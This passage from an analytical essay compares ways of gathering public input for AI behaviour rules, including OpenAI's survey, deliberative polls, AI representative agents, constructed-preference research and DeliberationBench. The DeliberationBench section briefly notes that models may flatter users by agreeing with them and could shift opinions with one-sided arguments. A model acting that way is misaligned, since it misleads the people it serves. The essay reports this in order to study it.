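Much of the difference between the methods lies in which of four features they include. The first is concrete examples, which let participants judge a particular reply instead of a general principle. The second is a prediction that can turn out wrong, which participants record before they see what happens. The third is discussion, which lets participants hear one another's reasons before giving a final view. The fourth is a sample that resembles the community closely enough to show how common each view is.

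Two early projects consulted people in different ways. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot and then voted on a selection of them. Participants did not discuss the principles or judge sample replies. In STELA, a Google DeepMind project published in 2024, participants did both. STELA held discussion groups with people from communities that AI developers in the United States seldom consult, and did not try to represent the whole population.

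| Method | Concrete examples | Prediction that can fail | Discussion | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opinion survey | Seldom | No | No | Usually |
| Ranking of sample replies | Yes | No | No | Possible |
| Collective Constitutional AI | No | No | No | Americans only |
| STELA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deliberative poll | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Principles derived from people's reasons | Yes | No | No | Depends on the data |
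| AI representatives, which argue on people's behalf | Possible | No | By proxy | Possible |
| Speculative artefact session | Yes | If the organiser asks for one | Usually | Rarely |

Surveys and artefact-based methods therefore differ in several ways at once. Suppose 24 tenants discuss a scene and write a better clause than a company could derive from 1,000 questionnaires. The scene may have helped, but so may the discussion or the two hours the tenants spent on the subject. Organisers can also combine parts of the methods. Participants in a deliberative poll can discuss a written scene, and survey respondents can predict a model's reply before seeing it, which adds only one question.

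### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey built on concrete examples. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each saw 5 to 20 possible user requests, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their choices, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

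OpenAI chose requests on which people might reasonably differ, and had a model write answers that reflected different opinions. This variety matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which presents a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries, warns that the answers people compare are often too alike to reveal the main differences in their values. If all four answers to a question about immigration summarise both sides, ranking them can't show that someone wanted the model to take a side.

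To compare the public's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

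The 80% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. Having it rank the answers with and without the Spec would have shown how much of the agreement was due to the Spec.

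OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher's method worked better on at least one subtle case, a conversation with an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but it would not scale to many more participants.

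Staff then decided which proposals to accept. One accepted proposal changed the wording on political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old wording allowed "general" persuasive content, and the new wording allows content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that had substantial support from participants. OpenAI rejected more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

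OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec still barred erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts. According to the document, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first version appeared in May 2024, so on this point the survey confirmed a demand the company already knew about.

OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content exposes a weakness of the survey format. Someone who ranks four answers to one request for a campaign message isn't judging the effect of millions of such messages, which is the danger OpenAI had in mind. The company acknowledges that participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing erotica against children's safety, for example. The survey also gave them no chance to hear OpenAI's objections and respond. Some might have changed their rankings, while others might have had good replies.

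OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether the wording reflected what they meant. It lists this as a limitation, along with the small sample, the requirement to read English and its own selection of the requests. It concentrated on views participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking clauses, which gives the public least influence over the rules that no user can override.

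### Predicting judgements from the survey

The survey did lead to a test of prediction, which few of these projects have attempted. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) scored new answers using the survey's roughly 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and an answer scored well if it met the criteria they had rated highly.

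The researchers prepared revised answers to 140 of the requests and asked 982 people, 685 from the first survey and 297 new, to rank them alongside the original favourite. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for a request, the scores put about 75% of the pairs in the right order. Averages are easier to predict because individual quirks and careless answers partly cancel out.

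The criteria worked for the newcomers as well as for the people who had written them, which is encouraging. But the test used only requests from the original survey, with new answers.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list of at most four compatible criteria for each request. It matched the averaged rankings as well as the full list did, but it left out disagreements. One request came from a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted a clear moral objection and also a neutral tone that did not scold. The short list includes neither, but keeps a warning about legal penalties, a challenge to the stereotype and two other points. A drafter who saw only that list would not learn that participants disagreed about how far the model should moralise, which a clause would have to settle.

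### Deliberative polls about AI

Participants in a deliberative poll can hear objections that OpenAI's respondents never heard. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls about AI. Its *Navigating the Future of AI* describes one held with Meta, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should interact with people. Its *AI Wearables* describes another, in which the lab asked 300 Americans and 250 Indians about privacy and wearable devices.

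In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for a user. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India took part. Academics and non-profits checked the briefing for balance, and participants discussed the proposals online in small groups and questioned experts.

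Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks. In discussion, they were open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of making assumptions. Some of these conclusions could go into a specification almost as they are. "Ask for approval before completing a payment" is much more useful to a drafter than a finding that, say, 60% of people trust AI agents.

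The lab's announcement describes these views but gives no figures for how far opinion moved, and it does not report that any company changed a product. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards. A Meta vice-president said technology serves people better when it is grounded in their feedback. However good the discussion was, the exercise counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

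Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on regulation. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The Act concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing, not generative AI, so the results are of little use for deciding how a chatbot should answer.

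The Colorado samples were also small. If the lab compared the share of Colorado participants who supported a proposal at the end with the share in the control group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points. For the national samples, the gap could be up to about nine points. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but it still needs a control group, because people change their answers even when nobody has tried to persuade them.

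### Whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom

Different changes of opinion during a discussion can produce the same average rating. Suppose three tenants rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 before they discuss it, an average of 5. If their ratings become 4, 6 and 8, the average rises to 6 because the two less favourable tenants have warmed to the proposal, and the tenants stay in the same order. The average would also be 6 if their ratings became 7, 5 and 6, but the proposal's strongest critic would now be its strongest supporter.

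Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured this reordering in two of Meta's forums, one on the metaverse in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of participants before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the order did not change. In the second tenants' example, one pair keeps its order and two reverse, so τ is −1/3.

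| | 2022 forum | 2023 forum |
|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| People in the control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Median τ after deliberation | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median τ in the control group | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions with more reordering after deliberation | 69 of 71 (97%) | 41 of 44 (93%) |

On nearly every question, deliberation did more than move everyone in parallel, but the additional reordering was small. In the 2023 forum, a τ of 0.327 means that about 66% of pairs kept their order, compared with 69% in the control group.

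The control group's figure is more striking because its members received no briefing and joined no discussion, yet almost a third of pairs changed order between one survey and the next. Some of these reversals are trivial, since a one-point change can reverse the order of two people with similar scores. Even so, a single survey answer is an unreliable guide to what an individual thinks. The average for a large sample can be much steadier, because people move in both directions.

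Deliberation did not reliably produce agreement either. In 2022, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions among people who deliberated, compared with two in the control group. In 2023, this happened on four of 44 questions among people who deliberated, compared with one in the control group.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that reordering means people reconsidered, but it could also mean that they were tired by the final survey and answered less carefully. A third event, held in 2021 with American colleges and universities, gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers had transcripts of this event and used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups. Groups moved further towards a proposal when members spoke in its favour, and the link was stronger when speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes. Whether the arguments were new made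 no detectable difference.

Support in the discussion also predicted changes among people who said nothing, so a person's final view may have depended partly on which group they were in. On the study's scale, a group whose statements were halfway between neutral and supportive moved about 0.8 points out of ten further towards the proposal than a group whose statements were neutral. The researchers did not control what people said, so this is a correlation. A single artefact session with 24 people cannot average out such differences between groups the way a poll with 116 groups can.

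### Deriving principles from people's reasons

Critics often object that surveys record what people prefer but not why. Bell and colleagues reply with an argument that starts from an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two possible replies both politely ask for an explanation, and the person judging them prefers the longer one because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive in asking the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only the choice might naturally infer that people like detail.

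Grounded Constitutional AI collects people's written reasons for preferring one AI reply to another and has a language model restate each reason as a general principle. It groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. It also draws on separate statements in which people described how AI should behave in general, without reference to a particular reply. In the test, each source supplied five of the constitution's ten principles.

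Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare this constitution with one that a language model had inferred from choices alone. Forty-one preferred this constitution for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they were no more likely to agree with this constitution's principles than with the other's. Bell and colleagues conclude that the value of a constitution depends on more than the value of each principle taken separately.

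A simpler explanation is that the new constitution included general statements of values and the other one did not. People who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness to explain their preference all chose the new one. The comparison therefore shows that people want a constitution to cover those subjects, but not that recording reasons made it better. To test that, the researchers would have to build two constitutions from the same choices, one with the reasons and one without.

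Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons people gave for particular choices but 11.5% of the general statements. For safety, the figures were 2.5% and 10.7%. People seldom complain about a fault that the replies in front of them do not have, so a survey that uses ordinary replies from a well-behaved model will miss much of what they care about. An artefact can avoid this by showing a model that behaves badly.

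The method includes no step in which people say whether they accept the result. Bell and colleagues call its output a candidate constitution and say that developers should check it with the people it will affect.

Reasons can also combine a value with a mistaken prediction. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who wants a user in a health crisis to survive. She ranks highest the reply she thinks will save the user, but she is not a doctor and may be wrong. Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public only about objectives and left the rules to experts. About 600 Americans helped write and vote on objectives for conversations about mental health. Seven mental-health experts helped refine the objectives and then worked out rules to achieve them. Between 96% and 98% of the public supported the final objectives, compared with 76% for a complete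 policy on the same subject from an earlier process.

Konya and colleagues think the separation removed disagreements that were really about facts. They may be right, but the objectives may also have been too general for anyone to oppose, as in a poll on whether models should be honest. In that case, the disagreements remain, and the seven experts have to settle them when they decide what a model should do if two objectives conflict.

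### AI representatives

Few people can spare a weekend to discuss every clause of a specification. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a substitute in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf. In their main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities for AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

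In one version, participants joined the discussion alongside four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent represented them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget without any discussion. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single model. They rated the representative about as fair as taking part themselves.

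These scores measure how people felt about the process, and someone can be satisfied with a budget that ignores their priorities. Participants' own preferences also changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part instead. Anthis and colleagues had no control group that only answered the question twice, and the control groups in Meta's forums suggest that much of this change could have happened anyway. Only the small difference of 1.5 points between the two figures can be attributed to the method.

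The direct discussion included only one human, so the experiment did not compare representatives with a real deliberative poll. Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer a representative or a discussion with other people, and the participants split evenly. One participant felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

The most serious problem is that some agents have more influence than others. In almost 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, an agent had more influence over the budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if it spoke later. Agents based on Claude had the most influence and those based on Mistral the least. A tenant could therefore lose an argument because a neighbour had given better instructions or used a different model.

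Anthis and colleagues first had agents write policies in ordinary language, but the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. The researchers switched to budgets because these force people to give something up. Specification clauses are written in ordinary language, so AI representatives may hide the disagreements that a specification writer needs to find. The agents also rely on an interview held before the discussion, so they can only guess how a tenant would respond to a new argument.

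### Judging the methods by the same standards

The table below compares the methods on the four standards for good values data and on cost. "Not tested" means that none of the studies discussed here tested the method against that standard. The costs are rough judgements based on the participant and staff time each method needs.

| Method | Represents the community | Gives stable answers | Predicts new judgements | Reflects people and not the procedure | Cost |
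|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | Well, with a random sample | Individual answers change a lot; averages should be steadier | Not tested | Depends on the wording | Low |
| Ranking of sample replies | Well, with a random sample | Not tested | Modestly, for new answers to old requests | Depends on the requests and answers shown | Low to moderate |
| Deliberative poll | Well | Not tested after the event | Not tested | Depends on the briefing; many groups average out local influence | High |
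| Principles derived from reasons | As well as the original data | Not tested | Scored only on the choices that produced them | Depends on how a language model restates the reasons | Low if the reasons already exist |
| AI representatives | Well, with a random sample | Not tested | Not tested | Depends on each agent's instructions and model | Moderate |
| Speculative artefact session | Poorly | Not tested | Not tested | Depends on the artefact, facilitator and group | High per person |

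A survey or deliberative poll is clearly better than an artefact session for finding out how common a view is. A deliberative poll is worth its higher cost when people need information or opposing arguments to answer sensibly, as they did with tailored political content. Asking people to rank sample replies is probably enough for a clause on tone.

An artefact session is better used first, when nobody yet knows what to ask. Suppose a session on rent arrears shows that tenants want the assistant to explain their situation but not to agree payments with them. The housing association could then show both kinds of reply to 400 randomly chosen tenants and estimate support for each to within about five percentage points. If it had started with the survey, it might have asked only whether the assistant should discuss arrears, and the answers would have mixed views on explaining with views on agreeing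 payments.

This division of labour is only a reasonable guess, because none of these studies gave the same clause to one group with a speculative artefact and to another with a survey or deliberative poll. Botender's comparison of provocations with ordinary cases comes closest, but both kinds of case were written examples and nobody discussed them. A fair comparison would have to change one feature of the method at a time. Until someone runs one, organisers cannot cite evidence that an artefact produces a better clause than a well-designed survey.

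## When the artefact creates the value it was meant to reveal

Even if artefacts reliably changed people's minds, an organiser would not know whether the changes revealed values those people already held. Suppose a housing association is considering the clause "Tell tenants bluntly when a plan is bad." One tenant gives it 2 out of 7 because she dislikes the idea of a machine being rude. She then watches two acted scenes in which a man plans to clear his rent arrears with a high-interest loan. In one, the assistant politely suggests comparing rates, and he takes the loan. In the other, it tells him, "Don't. By March you'd owe twice as much," and he rings a debt adviser. She now gives the clause 6.

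She may have had no settled view about blunt assistants until the actors gave her one, in which case her new score is a product of the scene. The drafters would then be wrong to conclude that she had valued candour all along and needed an example to recognise it. If she had instead watched a blunt reply drive a frightened man away, she might have given the clause a 1. This is the most serious objection to using artefacts as evidence of values, and better recruitment or record-keeping would not resolve it.

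### Constructed preferences

Psychologists first used bets to study the problem. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

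Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the risky one. Yet 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

People's choices and prices remained inconsistent even when they bet real money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports that visitors to a Las Vegas casino played similar bets with their own chips. Among the favourable bets, they chose the safe one 229 times, but priced the risky one higher in 185 of those cases (81%). They chose the risky one 255 times and priced the safe one higher in only 25 of those cases (10%), so carelessness is a poor explanation for the reversals.

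Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. When choosing, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. The two questions therefore produce different preferences, and neither is obviously the true one. In an interview Lichtenstein and Slovic published, a student who had chosen the safe bet three times and priced the risky one higher three times told Lichtenstein he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

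According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, two economists listed 13 possible flaws in the research on preference reversals, controlled for them and still found reversals. Others eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People never face these conditions when they give opinions about AI. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering.

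That remark may go too far. According to *Values and preferences*, "constructed" can simply mean that a preference varies with context, and in this sense all preferences are constructed. The gamblers surely knew that they liked large prizes and good odds, but they seem to have lacked a fixed way to weigh one against the other. The tenant may likewise have long cared about both courtesy and keeping people out of debt, and made up only the trade-off between them, which is unfortunately what the clause has to settle.

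Surveys can also create the values they are meant to reveal. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) found that people favoured cleaner air more when they chose between improvements, and consumer goods more when they said what they would pay. Slovic reports that 41% of respondents reversed their preference when comparing improved air quality with a better computer. A larger sample would not help, because most of these reversals go in the same direction. In OpenAI's survey, participants ranked whole answers and rated separate criteria, so someone could have ranked a blunt answer first and still rated gentleness as the most important criterion.

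Deliberative polls have this problem too. Their participants have more information and hear more arguments, but they still answer on a scale that somebody chose, after a briefing that brought certain considerations to mind. Artefact sessions share the problem with other methods and add several of their own.

### How artefacts mislead

People tend to stay close to the first example they see, an effect called anchoring. Each of the Japanese museum workshops opened with a demonstration that tested whether moving stripes on several screens could alter where participants walked. A group of mostly children later proposed steering pedestrians through their psychological responses, an idea that Kubota and colleagues trace to the demonstration. Someone who read only the proposal might conclude that children want signs that steer people.

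Design fixation is a broader habit of sticking to a narrow set of ideas. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch characters for a kind, caring chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features, and had 20 minutes to draw as many different ideas as possible. A third worked unaided, a third could search Google Images, and a third could generate pictures with Midjourney.

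The Midjourney group's sketches shared the most features with the example. On average, this group also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than the unaided group. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues scored originality from 0 to 1, according to how few other participants had drawn the same kind of character, and the Midjourney group averaged about 0.03 lower, a difference they call negligible. Google Images increased fixation almost as much as Midjourney did, and its users drew fewer sketches than the Midjourney group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pictures keep people close to an example, but weak evidence that AI makes them unoriginal.

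The prompts help to explain the result. More than half of the 117 prompts mentioned a robot or chatbot, and 44% of the pictures Midjourney returned were humanoid robots. One participant admitted, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it." Another typed "goddess", a prompt unrelated to robots, and then drew three women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement", because the participant moved away from the original example but fixated on the AI's pictures instead. An organiser therefore cannot assume that a group's idea is its own just because it differs from the starting picture.

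Vividness can also mislead by making one memorable case outweigh many ordinary ones. The tenant saw a blunt reply save a man from a bad loan, but not how many people would stop using the assistant after getting one. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found that vivid presentation alone often made little difference, though individual case histories tended to sway people more than statistics did. A speculative scene is in effect an invented case history. The facilitator could add invented frequencies: "Of 100 tenants who get a blunt warning, 10 drop a bad plan and 15 never use the assistant again." If the tenant's score then falls from 6 to 3, her first score was probably based mostly on the single success.

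Participants may also try to give the facilitator what they think the facilitator wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Kubota and colleagues report that one participant at the museum asked whether the imagined city had to include signs. The question was sensible, because the researchers worked on digital signs and every starting picture contained them. A participant who had guessed that signs were required, without asking, might have suggested them out of politeness. The groups that accepted every rule PolicyPad suggested may have been deferring to the software in a similar way.

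Finally, a generator can introduce stereotypes and habits from its training data. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes language models as drawing on one centralised distribution, so separate sessions produce similar results even when the prompts differ somewhat. *FocusGen* (2026) cites research by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made their ideas more alike. Image models also learn from very large collections, so they probably have a similar effect.

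This weakens the precaution of running several groups and comparing their conclusions. Suppose three groups ask the same model for pictures of a vulnerable tenant, and it always draws a frail old woman. All three might recommend larger text and a slower pace without considering a young man too depressed to open his post. Their agreement would look like evidence about the community even though it came from the model.

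A careful session record can reveal each of these effects, although every sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Effect | Sign in the record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Proposals resemble the first example more than the notes participants wrote before seeing it | The example reminded them of something they cared about |
| Fixation | Each round produces fewer kinds of idea, and the group keeps details nobody requested | The group is deliberately narrowing its options |
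| Vividness | Scores move sharply, and the reasons retell the scene without mentioning how often it would happen | The scene revealed a consequence that matters even if it is rare |
| Demand effects | People praise the artefact aloud but score it lower in private, or repeat the facilitator's phrases | The facilitator put their own view well |
| Stereotyped images | The same feature appears in several groups' pictures and then in their proposals, but in nobody's earlier notes | The groups independently liked the feature |

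If a participant wants to please the organiser even on paper, private scores will not reveal it. It helps to have someone with no stake in the result run the session and tell participants that criticism is useful. Swapping artefacts between groups can also help show whether a view depends on the participants or on the artefact they saw.

### Whether the better-informed judgement should count

Suppose the organiser has ruled out all these effects as far as possible, and the tenant still rates the clause 2 before the scenes and 6 afterwards. An obvious reason to prefer the 6 is that she knew more when she gave it.

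The philosopher Peter Railton offers a well-known version of this view in *Moral Realism* (1986). He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk, but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. If Lonnie knew all the facts about his condition, he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual situation.

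This account supports part of the tenant's revision. She had assumed that a polite warning would be enough, and the scene showed her that someone in a hurry might ignore it. If that is true of real tenants, her later judgement rests on better information. The facilitator can test how much this fact contributed by telling another group that people often miss hedged warnings, without acting out the scene. If their scores rise as much, the information was probably responsible, and the acting was unnecessary.

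But the scenes left her far from fully informed. A version of her with all the facts would also know how often blunt advice is wrong, whom it humiliates and how many people it drives away. Railton's standard requires her to appreciate these facts as vividly as the one success she watched. A demonstration can add a fact and still make her overall picture less accurate, so her later judgement is not necessarily better informed.

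Connie Rosati raised a more fundamental objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Knowing what a way of life is like may require living it, and living it can change the person who then has to judge. To compare two assistants, the tenant might have to spend a year with each. A year of blunt replies could make her less sensitive to rudeness, or less patient with people who need reassurance. She might then prefer the blunt assistant, but she could reasonably ask now why that later preference should bind her. The order would matter too, because after a year of bluntness she could not try the gentle assistant as the person she was before.

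L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) distinguishes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, such as the taste of an unfamiliar fruit, from experiences that also change what they care about, as having a child may do. Watching two short scenes may teach the tenant how a blunt machine sounds, but it is unlikely to change what she cares about, so Rosati's objection is weak against a single session. It is much stronger against evidence from people who have used an assistant every day for months, particularly children, even though these users are better informed.

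Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The association could apply this by keeping the polite assistant as the default and offering a month's trial of the blunt one. Before starting, tenants would write down which changes in themselves they would regard as bad, such as becoming afraid to ask for help. At the end, they would read their notes before deciding whether to continue, so that they consider their earlier judgement but are not bound by it. The trial works only where each person can have a separate setting, and it would not settle how the assistant should write to neighbours.

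### Whether the judgement that lasts should count

Someone might instead give authority to whichever judgement survives further reflection, much as in Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. The organiser then doesn't have to imagine a perfectly informed tenant, but only to wait, present new considerations and ask again.

Research on constructed preferences shows why waiting matters. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students choose between two imaginary jobs. One offered higher pay and more holiday, and the other a private office and a shorter commute. The students rated these features before they saw the offers, when they chose and a week later. When they chose, their ratings shifted to favour the job they had picked, so someone who took the higher-paid job would tend to mind working in a cubicle less. A week later, the desirability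 ratings had returned to about their original level. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes.

An organiser who collects scores at the end of a session might therefore record preferences that will not last until participants get home. But the tenant's revision could last longer, because she had learned that a polite warning might fail, while the students had learned nothing new about cubicles or commuting. The students were also judging hypothetical jobs, and nobody has run the same test on clauses for an AI model.

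Suppose the association asks her to score the clause again a week later. If she now gives it a 2, the scene may have swayed her only briefly, or she may have forgotten a good reason for her earlier score. If she still gives it a 6, she may have thought it over, or she may remember her previous answer and want to be consistent. The association needs to ask for her reason as well as her score, as it needed to in the session.

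A new challenge is more informative than a delay. In another scene, the assistant bluntly tells a woman not to bother applying to a hardship fund, though she would have qualified. The tenant might abandon the clause, or keep it on condition that the assistant is blunt only about facts it has checked. If she keeps it, her support has survived an example chosen to undermine it, and the drafters have a better clause.

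Lasting judgements can still depend on how people reached them. Two tenants with similar views might watch the same scenes in opposite order. One might come to see the hardship fund as an exception to a good rule, while the other sees the loan as an exception to a bad one. Suppose both have thought carefully and still hold their views a month later. That is evidence that neither was merely excited by a scene, but the association can't use it to decide which of them to follow.

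### Whether a fair procedure is enough

If no judgement has special authority, perhaps the clause's legitimacy has to come from how people reached it. Researchers who study constructed preferences tend to take this view. Slovic writes that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, compare survey designers to architects, who must "build a defensible expression of value", rather than to archaeologists, who uncover something already there.

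A facilitator then has a responsibility similar to a doctor's. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent. If patients construct their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps shape the decision as well as informing it. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and avoid dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules for this.

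On this view, the association should ask whether the tenant and people who disagree with her could accept the process that moved her from a 2 to a 6. It need not decide which score shows how much she "really" values bluntness. The original session would fail this test because both its scenes favoured the clause, one by showing politeness doing harm and the other by showing bluntness doing good. A fairer session would include the hardship-fund scene, let critics of the clause choose some of the material and allow her to change her answer later. If she then gave the clause a 6, the association could present that as her judgement after a fair hearing, without claiming she had always held that value.

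But fairness also depends on facts and values. Showing one success and one failure looks balanced, but it would be misleading if blunt warnings succeeded nine times out of ten. Two fair sessions could also reach opposite conclusions because their members spoke in a different order. A fair procedure can give the association permission to adopt a clause, but a mistaken belief about loans is still not a good reason to adopt it.

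A fair procedure is still the most practical basis for writing a specification, provided the facts are right and the judgement has been seriously challenged. The drafters should keep both the 2 and the 6, with the reasons, so that they can correct factual errors without treating every change of taste as progress.

### DeliberationBench

Following the procedural view, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI model's influence on people's opinions by measuring how closely it resembles the influence of a deliberative poll. People can then accept a change of opinion as legitimate without first agreeing on which opinion is correct.

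The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half concerned chatbot behaviour, and some concerned taxes, voting or energy. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters were to discuss their topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

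The discussions averaged about ten minutes. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move as it had in the deliberative polls. This link was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about chatbots, and the control group showed no sign of it. The six models had very similar effects.

In the polls on political issues, opinions had become less spread out after deliberation, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points. But after the conversations with models, opinions were slightly more spread out, and the partisan gap had hardly changed. The increase in spread was not significantly different from the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter users by agreeing with them, although they did not test this.

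An organiser could apply the same standard to artefacts. One of the chatbot proposals, that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default", is close to the tenant's question. The organiser could show the loan scenes to a sample of Americans, measure how their support for the proposal changed and compare this with the change in the original poll. One proposal would prove little, because two changes have an even chance of going in the same direction by luck, so a useful test would need artefacts on many subjects. With ten unrelated proposals, the probability of nine or more matching by luck would be about 1%.

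Even a close match would not show why people's views changed. A balanced briefing might increase support for blunt assistants by presenting evidence about debt, while the scenes might increase it by showing a grateful man. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests and do not want developers to train models to maximise the match.

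The standard also assumes that deliberation changes minds mainly through information, reflection and discussion. The researchers state this assumption openly, and it is reasonable but open to challenge. In the earlier forum with American colleges and universities, people's final views moved with the support voiced in their group, even if they said nothing themselves. Some of that movement may have been conformity. A poll's briefing can also leave out a concern that an artefact would reveal.

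DeliberationBench cannot settle whether artefacts are better than deliberative polls, because any insight that moved opinion differently from a poll would count against the artefact. Hewitt and colleagues recognise a similar problem with models, which might sometimes influence people for the better in ways a poll would not, and they recommend investigating large differences individually.

The benchmark is therefore more useful for flagging possible problems than for certifying results. If the loan scenes increased support for bluntness where a deliberative poll had reduced it, the organiser should recheck the record sheets before giving the scores to the drafters. The sheets might show that participants had noticed a danger the briefing omitted, or only that they were relieved when the man put down the loan form.

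## Testing whether the artefact added anything

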